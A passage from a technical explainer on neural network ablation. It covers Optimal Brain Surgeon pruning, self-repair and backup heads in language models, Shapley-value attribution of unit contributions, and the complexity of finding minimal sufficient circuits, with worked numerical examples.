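where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. The algorithm calculates the rise for every weight, deletes the weight with the smallest one, applies the changes to all the others, and starts again with a new inverse. An earlier method, Optimal Brain Damage, sets every off-diagonal entry to zero. Its estimate is then ½ · H_qq · w_q², and it leaves the other weights as they are.

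The calculation is easiest to follow for two hidden units that feed the same receiving unit, with outgoing weights of 1. Let the error be the average squared change in the receiving unit's total. H is then twice the table of average products of the activations. If h₁² and h₂² both average 1, removing unit 1 has these results:

| Average of h₁ · h₂ | Error without readjustment | New weight of unit 2 | Error with readjustment |
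|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The more alike the two activations are, the more of unit 1's contribution unit 2 can replace. The last row is the pair of identical units, where the formula gives the same doubling we found by hand. H has no inverse in that case, but Hassibi and Stork add a tiny constant along its diagonal, which makes the result very nearly exact. With more units, the remaining error is the removed unit's squared outgoing weight times the average square of the part of its activation that a weighted sum of the other units' activations can't reproduce.

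The method also handles cancellation. If the outgoing weights are 5 and −5 and the activations are always equal, the method deletes the weight of 5 and adds 5 to the other weight, which becomes 0. It can't repair the dependent network in the same way unless the two activations are correlated, because if they are uncorrelated, neither unit can reproduce the other's contribution.

Hassibi and Stork found large off-diagonal entries in every problem they examined. In one, they trained a network with nine weights to switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on, then compared three methods of removing a single weight. Deleting the smallest weight, or the one Optimal Brain Damage chose, left a network that could not solve the task even after more training. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight, adjusted the others, and reached zero error without retraining. When they repeated the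 test from other starting weights, the other methods sometimes chose a suitable weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon always did.

On three benchmark tasks, the MONK's problems, Optimal Brain Surgeon cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with no loss of accuracy. These networks were tiny. For a model with 8 billion weights, the full Hessian it uses would have 64 billion billion entries.

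Current versions work on one layer at a time and try to preserve that layer's output instead of the final error. *Compressing Language Models for Specialized Domains* (2025) gives the formula for language models, in which H depends only on the activations that enter the layer. For the outgoing weights of 14,336 hidden units, H has about 206 million entries, which is manageable. H is the same for every receiving unit, so deleting a hidden unit amounts to replacing its activation with the best weighted sum of the others in the input to every receiving unit.

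Readjustment makes the problem of duplicates worse. In the table above, plain removal of either of two identical units causes an average squared change of 1. Readjustment reduces this to 0, because the remaining unit can replace the removed one. Removing both still causes a change of 4 if no other unit can replace them, since the lost signal is 2h. Once one has been removed, the other can no longer be replaced, so its score has to be recalculated.

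Hassibi and Stork recalculate after every deletion. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) compares its own method with a faster version, which ranks all the connections once, removes the lowest in a single pass, and shifts their signals to correlated inputs without recalculating H. Two near-duplicates could both rank near the bottom and be removed together, each with its signal reassigned to the other. SparseGPT, which *OBS-Diff* (2025) describes, avoids this without a full recalculation. It goes through the weights in a fixed order and updates the inverse as it removes them, so each weight's score reflects the earlier deletions.

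## Does the rest of the network compensate when a unit is removed?

Optimal Brain Surgeon compensates for a deletion by adjusting the remaining weights. Later units can also offset part of a removal when the remaining weights stay fixed, because their outputs change when their inputs do.

Suppose a unit adds 1 to the output, and a later unit subtracts 0.6 times the value it reads there, leaving 0.4. Without the first unit, the later one subtracts nothing, so the output is 0. Removing the first unit therefore changes the output by only 0.4, even though its direct contribution is 1.

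The direct effect of removing a unit is the change in the output when every later unit keeps the activation it had in the intact network. The total effect, which an ordinary ablation measures, is the change when later units can respond. In this example, the direct effect is 1 and the total effect is 0.4. Researchers call the difference, here 0.6, self-repair. The later unit follows the same rule before and after the removal, although the name suggests a reaction to damage.

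A network in which a later unit does take over part of the work can give the same two figures:

| What the later unit does | It writes, intact | Output, intact | It writes, after the removal | Output, after the removal | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erases part of the signal | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Takes over part of the work | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |

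To tell these networks apart, we have to look at what the later unit writes in the intact network.

The total effect can also be larger than the direct effect. If later units depend on a unit's output, removing that unit can greatly harm the network's performance even if the unit has no direct effect on the answer.

### The running sum in a transformer

This kind of response is easy in a transformer because every later layer reads the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output, and can add a vector that points in the opposite direction to an earlier component's output. The earlier output is still a term in the final sum, so direct logit attribution can measure the component's direct effect, with the normalisation scale held fixed.

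This structure lets researchers locate self-repair. They run the model with and without a component and record every later component's direct contribution both times. The changes in those contributions, plus any change due to the final normalisation, account for the difference between the removed component's direct and total effects.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes an early example of compensation in GPT-2 Small, on prompts where the model has to name the person who receives something. Attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. Backup name movers start doing this when the researchers knock out the regular ones. The model also has negative name movers, which make the right name less likely in the intact model, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.

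The same researchers suspected dropout was the cause, but *The Hydra Effect* reports similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model trained without dropout. A team at Google DeepMind tested the model on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. They removed one whole layer of attention heads or feed-forward units at a time by replacing the layer's output with what it had produced on other prompts.

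On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect. The team had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that rely on it.

The remaining layers compensated in two ways. Removing attention layer 18, for instance, made attention layer 20 raise the answer's logit more than it had in the intact model. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the top token, lowered it less. Together, these responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest.

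When the team removed early layers, changes in later attention layers contributed more to the compensation. When they removed attention layer 23, nearly all the compensation came from feed-forward layers that erased less. The compensation for layer 23 also rose almost linearly with the size of its direct effect, and a straight line explained 92 per cent of the variation between prompts.

These results show that self-repair doesn't require dropout, but not why it develops. The team conjectures that training itself may occasionally break components and so favour networks that tolerate the loss.

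### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and prompts for one task may not be typical. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads on ordinary text in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They removed each head by replacing its output with its output on unrelated text. Most of their measurements used the 2 per cent of tokens on which the head had its largest direct effect.

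Rushing and Nanda found that many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. When they removed the same head, changes later in the network sometimes offset very little of the loss and sometimes more than offset it, raising the correct token's logit. Some heads had large direct effects that were not clearly related to the effect of removing them.

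Part of the self-repair came from the final normalisation, which divides the running sum by a scale proportional to its length. If S is the scale in the intact model and S′ the scale after the removal, and no later component responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and removing the head shortens the sum so that S/S′ is 1.02. The remaining 9.5 is then scaled up by 1.02 to 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

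The last layer of Pythia-160M offers a clean test because its heads' outputs feed only into the final normalisation. For one of these heads, Rushing and Nanda found that S/S′ was above 1 on 91 per cent of the tokens when they replaced the head's output with values from other text, 99 per cent when they used the mean and 100 per cent when they used zero. Zeroing another head could raise the correct token's logit even where that head had been supporting the token.

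They estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, but present this as a rough figure. The raw shares on individual tokens were often extreme, so before averaging they set negative shares to 0 and shares above 100 per cent to 100. The 30 per cent is a share of the direct effect, although the paper elsewhere describes it as a share of the self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the compensation to single neurons. They removed an attention head just before the last feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, selected the tokens on which that layer compensated most, and identified the neuron that compensated most on each token. In the intact model, this neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit, even though the layer as a whole raised it. After the removal, the neuron lowered it less. On more than 40 per cent of the tokens tested in Llama-7B,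 the top compensating neuron of the 11,008 in the last layer made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect.

Choosing the most helpful neuron separately for each token inflates this figure, because some of the thousands of small changes will help by chance. Rushing and Nanda note that about 40 per cent of the neurons changed noticeably and that many of these changes cancelled out. The helpful neurons also differed between prompts. In the Pythia model, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16 per cent of the tokens with the strongest self-repair. The results are good evidence that some neurons erase less after a removal, but not that a fixed set of neurons does the repair.

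Rushing and Nanda suggest that the network may compensate because many layers each reduce whatever error remains in the running sum. If an early head fails to copy a name, the name still needs to be copied, and a later head can do so. The backup name movers fit this idea, since they also copy names in ordinary text when nothing has been removed. They also started to copy names on the original task when Rushing and Nanda fed them the running sum that the regular name movers read. However, heads that do some very basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to have backups.

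### Every ablation as a dose

Removing a unit compares only two states, so it can't show whether a later unit switches on when a signal disappears or changes in proportion to the signal. In the preprint *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore varied the signal in steps. They conclude that self-repair is the release of opposition that was already present before the signal was reduced.

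They start with pairs of matched prompts, such as a true statement and a false version of it. If a unit's activation is a on the current prompt and a′ on its partner, the midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2, and replacing the activation with any value v amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the unit's activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between its activations on the two prompts, so the unit no longer distinguishes them. A dose of −1 sets it to the activation from the partner prompt, which reverses the unit's signal.

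On this scale, zeroing a unit can be a strange intervention. Suppose the activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one:

| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

Zeroing this unit more than reverses its signal on the true statement and makes it 50% stronger on the false one. If the activations were 3.2 and 2.8, zeroing would be a dose of −15 on the true statement. If the data contain as many true statements as false ones, the mean is close to the midpoint on average, but it can still be far off for a pair whose activations are close together. If the replacement value comes from another input, the dose depends on which input the experimenter draws.

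Uncontrolled doses might explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found. But Ahmad and colleagues didn't repeat that experiment, and ordinary text has no matched partner to define the dose.

Their main claim is that a later unit's contribution changes almost linearly with the dose given to an earlier unit:

contribution = own + γ · λ

"Own" is what the later unit contributes when the earlier one is at the midpoint, and γ is the slope. The later unit opposes the earlier one's signal if γ is negative and reinforces it if γ is positive. To measure the contribution, they replace the later unit's activation with the one it has on the partner prompt when the earlier unit is at the matching dose there, and record how much the gap between the right and wrong answers' logits shrinks. The contribution is positive if the later unit supports the right answer.

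### The True/False experiment

Ahmad and colleagues tested this by intervening on single neurons, whereas the earlier studies removed heads and layers. They used four chat models that had to judge statements as true or false, with 478 to 598 pairs per model. They looked for neurons that carry the verdict and found one in the Llama model and two in each of the others. Giving these core neurons the opposite signal removed 53 to 57 per cent of the gap between the right and wrong answers.

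They then measured 81 directions downstream of a core neuron. Most are single neurons, and the rest are parts of the output of an attention head or feed-forward layer. They chose the directions before running any doses, by looking for output weights that promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" or "wrong".

| Model | Directions | With a reliable slope | Opposing | Reinforcing | Variance explained at new doses |
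|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 91% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 22 | 17 | 14 | 3 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 90% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 23 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 65% |
| Total | 81 | 68 | 52 | 16 | – |

Of the 13 directions without a reliable slope, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. The ratio of 52 to 16 applies only to directions selected for their vocabulary, and a random sample of neurons might give a very different ratio.

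For the last column, Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then ran new measurements at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines predicted these fairly well, which is evidence against a sudden switch. But interpolating between the neighbouring measurements predicted them better, and so did a slightly curved line. Ahmad and colleagues accept that the test shows the response is smooth, but doesn't show that a straight line describes it best.

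Outside the range between the two natural activations, the lines soon fail. For one late neuron in the Mistral model, own is −0.393 and γ is −0.398:

| Dose | Contribution according to the line | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −0.79 | −0.76 |
| −1 (opposite signal) | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| −3 | 0.80 | 1.16 |
| −5 | 1.60 | 1.62 |
| −7 | 2.39 | 1.59 |

The measured values are averages over true and false statements. The neuron pushes against the right answer in the intact model and towards it at strongly negative doses. This reversal could be compensation, or the neuron could oppose the core neurons in the same way at every dose. The core neurons push towards the wrong answer at negative doses, so a neuron that opposes them pushes towards the right one.

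Ahmad and colleagues checked three units, one each in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and found that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the change. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's much larger figure, because deleting a signal often shortens the running sum, whereas swapping it for its opposite need not. Ahmad and colleagues say that experiments with deletion still need to control for normalisation.

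They also tried to predict the slopes from the weights, by measuring how closely the direction a core neuron writes in matches the direction a later unit reads from. Across the four models, the rank correlation between this match and the size of the slope was 0.55 to 0.82. The match doesn't predict a slope's sign, and it tracked the units' contributions in the intact model about as well as it tracked the slopes. This result supports the idea that the connections are built into the weights, but it doesn't separately confirm the linear rule.

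The main experiment covers only one task, with a one-word answer. To check a different task, they varied the signal of two of the name movers in GPT-2 Small over 300 prompt pairs. Seven of the known circuit's ten heads in later layers followed the rule, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope by far, −0.89, belonged to a negative name mover. Five of the seven were backup name movers, with slopes of −0.13 to −0.02 that add up to about a third of that. Most of the compensation in this circuit may therefore come from one head suppressing the correct name less.

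An eighth head, the other negative name mover, had a curved response, which straightened when Ahmad and colleagues also controlled the first negative name mover. This suggests that compensating heads respond to one another as well.

### A reaction or a release?

A gradual response counts against the idea that later units switch on when the network is damaged, but it doesn't show that they were opposing the signal beforehand. In the two networks at the start of this section, suppose the first unit's signal varies in proportion to λ. The later unit writes −0.6λ in the network that erases and 0.6 − 0.6λ in the network that takes over. The slope is −0.6 in both, so it can't distinguish release from takeover. The later unit's output in the intact network, where λ = 1, does differ. It is −0.6 in the network that erases and 0 in the network that takes over.

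By this test, there is strong evidence of release for many of the units with the steepest slopes. One neuron in the Qwen model lowers the gap between the right and wrong answers by about 2.9 in the intact model. But a unit can have a negative slope without opposing the right answer. One direction in the Mistral model supports the right answer by about 0.22 in the intact network, according to its line, and by 0.30 when the core's signal is at the midpoint. A backup head that contributes nothing until the name movers are gone would also have a negative slope, so the slopes of the backup name movers don't show that these heads were opposing anything.

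The earlier studies support the same conclusion for late feed-forward layers, which both the DeepMind team and Rushing and Nanda saw erase less after a removal. Attention layer 20 in Chinchilla behaved differently, pushing towards the answer more strongly than it had in the intact model. That looks more like the layer taking over the missing work, though this needn't involve detecting damage either. A later head may simply respond to work that is still undone.

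Ahmad and colleagues report that Oskin found, across 18 models, that the total signal against the predicted token was a median of seven times the signal for it, which would make standing opposition very common. They also cite Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who found that interactions between components on the name task grow linearly with the size of the change an experimenter makes.

A small removal effect means different things under the two explanations. If a later unit was erasing the removed unit's signal, the removed unit added little to the intact output. The total effect of 0.4 then correctly measures what its presence changed, and the direct contribution of 1 overstates it. If a later unit compensates after the removal, the intact output contained the removed unit's full contribution of 1, and the total effect is small because the network has spare capacity.

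Removing the later unit alone can separate the two cases. In the network that erases, this raises the output from 0.4 to 1. In the network that takes over, it changes nothing, because the later unit was adding nothing to the output. Removing both units together isn't enough to tell the networks apart, since the interaction is −0.6 in both, and in both the first unit's removal effect rises to 1 once the later unit is gone. According to Ahmad and colleagues, Gong and colleagues use this kind of increase to find backups, by removing the main components first and then looking for others whose removal effects have grown.

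## Can a joint effect be divided among the units that produce it?

In both earlier examples, the redundant pair and the dependent pair, removing both units lowered the output by 1. But the effects of removing each unit separately added up to 0 for the redundant pair and 2 for the dependent pair. A method from game theory divides the joint effect into shares that always add up to it.

### The Shapley value

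In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members. To apply it to a network, let V(S) be the output, or any score, when every unit outside the set S is ablated. If all the units start ablated and are restored one by one, a unit's Shapley value is the change in V when that unit is restored, averaged over all possible orders.

Two units have only two possible orders, so each unit returns first once and second once:

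| Case | Rise when restored first | Rise when restored second | Shapley value of each unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Dependence | 0 | 1 | ½ |

For n units, the value of unit i is

φᵢ = (1/n) · Σ [V(S with i) − V(S)] / (number of sets of the same size as S)

where the sum runs over every set S of the other units. Dividing by the number of sets gives each size of set the same total weight.

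The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the score with all units present minus the score with none.
- A unit that never changes the score, whichever others are present, gets zero.
- Two units that always have the same effect when added to the same set get equal shares.
- If a score is the sum of two other scores, a unit's share of it is the sum of its shares of those two.

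Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, illustrate the use of the last condition with hospitals that can't share their patients' data. Each hospital can calculate the shares on its own data, and adding these gives the shares for all the data together. They also write that the shares add up to the full network's score, but that holds only if the network scores zero with every unit removed. A classifier with every unit removed still gets some answers right by chance, so the shares of its accuracy add up to the full network's improvement over that level.

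### What equal shares hide

The value of ½ is the same for both pairs, so it can't tell us whether removing one unit would be harmless or would destroy the output. With two units, the Shapley value is the average of the removal effect and the restoration effect. Since the difference between those two effects is the interaction,

removal effect = Shapley value + ½ · interaction

For the redundant pair this gives ½ − ½ = 0, and for the dependent pair ½ + ½ = 1. We need both numbers to recover the effect of removing one unit.

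In a larger network, the interaction of two units can depend on which other units are present. An interaction index averages it over all sets S of the others:

index = average of [V(S with i and j) − V(S with i) − V(S with j) + V(S)]

If three units each have an activation of 1 and the output is their sum, capped at 1, then the interaction of the first two is 0 when the third is present, because the third alone keeps the output at its cap. When the third is absent, the interaction is −1. The index is −½, the average of the two, so it detects a redundancy that pairwise removals from the intact network miss.

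Calculating the index for each pair takes much more computation than calculating the shares alone. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) obtain each pair's index from three Shapley analyses. One treats the pair as a single unit, and the other two measure each unit with its partner removed. To cover all pairs of connections in a very small network, they had to cut the number of sampled orders from 1,000 to 100, which made the estimates less certain.

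A full table of pairs leaves out interactions among three or more units. A complete description needs a weight for every set of units. If x is 1 when a unit is present and 0 when it is absent, the redundant pair computes x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ and the dependent pair computes x₁x₂. The Shapley value divides each term equally among the units in it, so each unit gets 1 − ½ = ½ in the redundant pair and ½ in the dependent pair.

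Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, wrote out such a sum for five yeast genes that help cells survive ultraviolet light. It had 32 terms, of which they kept the six most significant:

survival ≈ e · (0.26d + 0.17c + 0.12a + 0.20cd + 0.15ad + 0.10ac)

Gene e appears in every term, so the predicted survival is zero without it. Without gene d, the predicted survival falls by 0.61. The shortened formula omits the fifth gene because its 4 per cent contribution was spread over many small terms. With 30 units instead of five genes, the full sum would have more than a billion terms.

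### From lesions to image classifiers

The method came to neural networks from the study of brain damage. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, argued that even simple neuronal systems must be studied by making several lesions at once. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which calculates each element's share from such experiments. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* applied it to the networks that control artificially evolved agents.

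Biologists can rarely test every combination of lesions. Kaufman and colleagues had data on how a small worm finds food for 31 of the 256 possible combinations of lesions to eight pairs of neurons. They trained a regression model to predict the rest, and it explained 65 to 80 per cent of the variation in results held back from training. The estimated shares of the joint effect can be more accurate than the individual predictions, because averaging the predictions cancels out errors that aren't consistently too high or too low.

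Researchers can test any combination of units in an artificial network, but there are far too many combinations to test them all. Inception-v3, the image classifier that Ghorbani and Zou studied, has 17,216 filters. Ghorbani and Zou "zero out" a filter by fixing its output at its average, and they reduce the computation in three steps.

1. **Sampling.** They draw a random order, remove the filters in that order and record how much the accuracy drops each time. Averaging a filter's drops over many random orders estimates its Shapley value.
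2. **Truncation.** Once accuracy falls below a threshold, they treat the network as dead and count all remaining drops as zero.
3. **Bandit sampling.** They look only for the 100 most important filters. For each filter they keep a range that probably contains its true value, and they continue sampling only the filters whose range still includes the 100th-largest value. (The name comes from the problem of choosing which slot machine to try next.)

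In SqueezeNet, a smaller network, ordinary sampling needed around 100,000 samples, while the bandit method needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters. The two methods ranked the filters almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.988. Truncation made the calculation about another ten times faster.

A few filters in Inception-v3 were critical. Removing the 10 most critical lowered accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 per cent, and removing the top 30 lowered it to chance. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

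Ghorbani and Zou compared ranking filters by Shapley value with ranking them by the effect of removing each one alone, using four image classes (carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells). They first excluded the filters that mattered most for overall accuracy. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values for a class then reduced accuracy on that class more than removing those with the largest individual effects. They show this result only as curves, but give numbers for the comparison with conductance, the gradient-based measure. For carousels, accuracy was 20 per cent after removing the top 10 filters by Shapley value and 64 per cent after removing the top 10 by conductance.

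This is good evidence that the method finds damaging groups of filters, but weaker evidence about each filter's share, because the test removes the filters together. The scores of ordinary filters are also hard to tell apart. The average share in Inception-v3 is at most 74 divided by 17,216, or about 0.004 percentage points, and the bandit method does not rank filters with shares that small.

Ghorbani and Zou also used negative values to repair a network that guesses gender from faces. Removing the filters that most reduced accuracy on a benchmark balanced by gender and skin colour raised accuracy on black women from 54.7 to 81.9 per cent, without retraining. They used the same benchmark to score the filters and to measure the improvement, so the gain on other faces could be smaller.

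### A network small enough to trace

Fakhar and Hilgetag worked with a network of 19 neurons that plays Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm designed its wiring. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. They removed each neuron and each connection in turn, then compared the results with Shapley values.

Removing neuron 0, the output for "no action", together with its 11 connections had little effect on the score, but removing only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single removal. The Shapley analysis ranked both the neuron and this connection first. It also gave a large negative value to a connection from one input to neuron 0 that had seemed unimportant when removed alone.

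This happens because the input excites neuron 0 and the loop inhibits it. Without the loop, neuron 0 becomes overactive and the agent keeps choosing to do nothing. If the input connection is also removed, neuron 0 stays quiet and the agent plays normally. Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect, in which a second lesion restores the function that the first one destroyed.

Here is a simplified version, with a score of 1 for normal play and 0 for an agent that freezes:

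| Connections present | Score |
|---|---|
| Loop and input | 1 |
| Loop only | 1 |
| Input only | 0 |
| Neither | 1 |

The removal effect is 1 for the loop and 0 for the input, while their Shapley values are ½ and −½. The input's Shapley value is negative because the input lowers the score when the loop is absent. Removing the input from the intact network doesn't improve the score, so a negative Shapley value alone doesn't justify deleting a unit. Ghorbani and Zou had to remove their filters to find out whether removal helped.

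Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give a biased ranking. This is convincing for the two connections, because single lesions can't show that one matters only because of the other. It is less convincing for neuron 0. Removing the neuron always removes its loop as well, so the loop can't explain why the neuron ranks first. The intact network plays about equally well without neuron 0, so the neuron's high value must come from networks in which other neurons are missing too.

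### Damaged networks and arbitrary units

The same difficulty affects Shapley values in general. Every set size has equal weight, so about half of the average comes from networks that lack at least half of their units. Such networks never occur in normal use, and they give later layers inputs much further from the usual ones than a single removal does. Truncation leaves out the worst of these networks, but the result is then no longer exactly the Shapley value. The shares also depend on the replacement value, since V differs for the same set when the missing units are set to zero rather than to their average.

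Shares can also change when we divide the network into units differently. Suppose the output is

y = max(0, 2h₁ + 2h₂ − 3)

and both activations are 1. The output is 1 with both units present and 0 otherwise, so each has a share of ½. Now split unit 2 into two copies with outgoing weights of 1. The network computes the same function, but the output is positive only if all three units are present, so each gets a third. Unit 1's share has fallen from ½ to ⅓, although nothing about unit 1 has changed.

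For language models, the most immediate obstacle is the amount of computation. Llama-3.1-8B has 459,000 hidden units, so following 10,000 random orders to the end would take about 4.6 billion evaluations, each on a whole batch of text.

### Removing a set or keeping only that set

Someone who wants to know which units produce a behaviour may only need to find a set that produces it together, without assigning each unit a share of the effect.

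Amjad and colleagues used cumulative removal, which ranks the units by some score and removes them one after another without restoring any. If two units are redundant with each other, the damage from losing both appears as soon as the second is removed. But if the two rank far apart, many other units will be removed in between, and it won't be clear which removals caused the damage.

Another approach is to learn a mask. Each unit gets a gate between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the gates while the network's weights stay fixed. The training objective is the loss plus a penalty for each open gate, so a gate closes unless its unit lowers the loss by more than the penalty. All the gates change together, so the search can account for interactions between units. Li and Janson used optimisation of this general kind to search for circuits in a language model, and compared the loss with the number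 of connections kept.

A mask can't determine which of two redundant units to keep. If the output is min(1, g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are the gates, any two gates that add up to 1 give the full output at the same penalty. Training could close either gate or leave both half open, depending on their initial values.

Once we have a candidate set, we can test it in two ways. The set is necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is removed. For the redundant and dependent pairs, the tests give these results:

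| Set tested | Output without the set | Output with only the set | Necessary? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One redundant unit | 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| One dependent unit | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Both units of either pair | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

The necessity and sufficiency tests give different results for a single redundant unit because its partner is present in the necessity test and absent in the sufficiency test. An experimenter would reject both units after running only the necessity test, but would accept either one as a full explanation after running only the sufficiency test.

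Shilov and colleagues applied both tests to groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and added a third. If the model's prediction barely depends on any hidden units in the layers being tested, every group in those layers will pass the sufficiency test, even an empty one. They therefore also required that removing nearly all the hidden units in those layers change the prediction substantially. The search was feasible at this scale because they used gradients to choose candidates and tested only those.

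A set can pass all three tests and still contain unnecessary units. For example, the six neurons for "an" work almost as well when any one is missing. An entire layer could also pass, so Shilov and colleagues limited the size of their groups.

Sufficiency also depends on what replaces the removed units. Hadad and colleagues searched for sufficient circuits in four image networks, replacing the values of all other units with zeros or averages. They then let the replaced units take any values that slightly altered images could produce. Only 33 to 63 per cent of the circuits, depending on the network and the replacement, stayed within the permitted error. Circuits that provably worked for all these values were about the same size, so the original searches had often kept the wrong units rather than too few.

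### How small is a minimal set?

Researchers usually prefer the smallest set that works, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with six units that respond to two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. The output is 1 if an odd number of the units are on, and 0 otherwise. One unit copies x₂, and another is always off. Two units copy x₁, and the other two are on when exactly one input is on. The units in each pair cancel, so the output always equals x₂.

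| Sufficient set | What is minimal about it | What could still be better |
|---|---|---|
| All units except the one that is always off | At least one unit is indispensable | Other units may be superfluous |
| The copy of x₂ and both copies of x₁ | Removing any one unit breaks it | Removing both copies of x₁ leaves it working |
| One copy of x₁ and one unit that is on when exactly one input is on | Removing any unit or group of units breaks it | A different set is smaller |
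| The copy of x₂ | No smaller set works | – |

A search that removes one unit at a time can stop at the second set, because the two copies of x₁ cancel each other and neither can be removed alone. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding units to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. One way to guarantee that condition is to count a set as sufficient only if it works for every combination of values the removed units can take over a region that includes the inputs being tested.

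A set of units is blocking if removing all of them leaves no sufficient set among the remaining units. Under the same condition, a smallest sufficient set is a smallest set that includes at least one member of every blocking set. In the redundant pair, the only blocking set is the two units together, so either unit alone is a smallest sufficient set. In the dependent pair, each unit is a blocking set by itself, so a sufficient set must include both.

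Hadad and colleagues used this link to check their results. They listed the blocking sets with up to three members and calculated the fewest units needed to include at least one from each. No sufficient set can be smaller than that. In some runs, the circuit they had found by removing one unit at a time had exactly that many units, which proves that it was as small as possible.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether any method could find such sets efficiently in multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain feed-forward networks. For most versions of the question, the answer is almost certainly no:

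| Problem | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient set of at most k units | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most k units whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a blocking set of at most k units | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Decide whether any k units from a given group can go without changing the output | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a sufficient set and one unit it can't lose | Efficient | Unknown |

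The first four problems have no known efficient solution in the worst case, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably even harder. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow, or if a set close to the smallest possible size is good enough. The fourth problem is manageable when the group is small, because one can then test every subset.

The last problem is easy because it requires so little. The output is right with all the units present and wrong with none, so if the units are removed one by one in any order, the removal of some unit must make it go wrong. A binary search can find such a unit. The first test removes the first half of the units. If the output is still right, the search continues in the second half, and otherwise in the first. For 459,000 units, this takes about 19 tests. But only one unit in the resulting set is known to be indispensable, and all the others could be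 superfluous.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that the usual automated searches, which try removing one component at a time, suit this easier problem but are unlikely to solve the harder ones. That would explain why the circuits these searches find often contain unnecessary parts and change with the search settings.

These results concern the worst case. Trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. The results also assume that the set must reproduce the network's output exactly. It is still an open question whether the problems become easier if a small error is acceptable.
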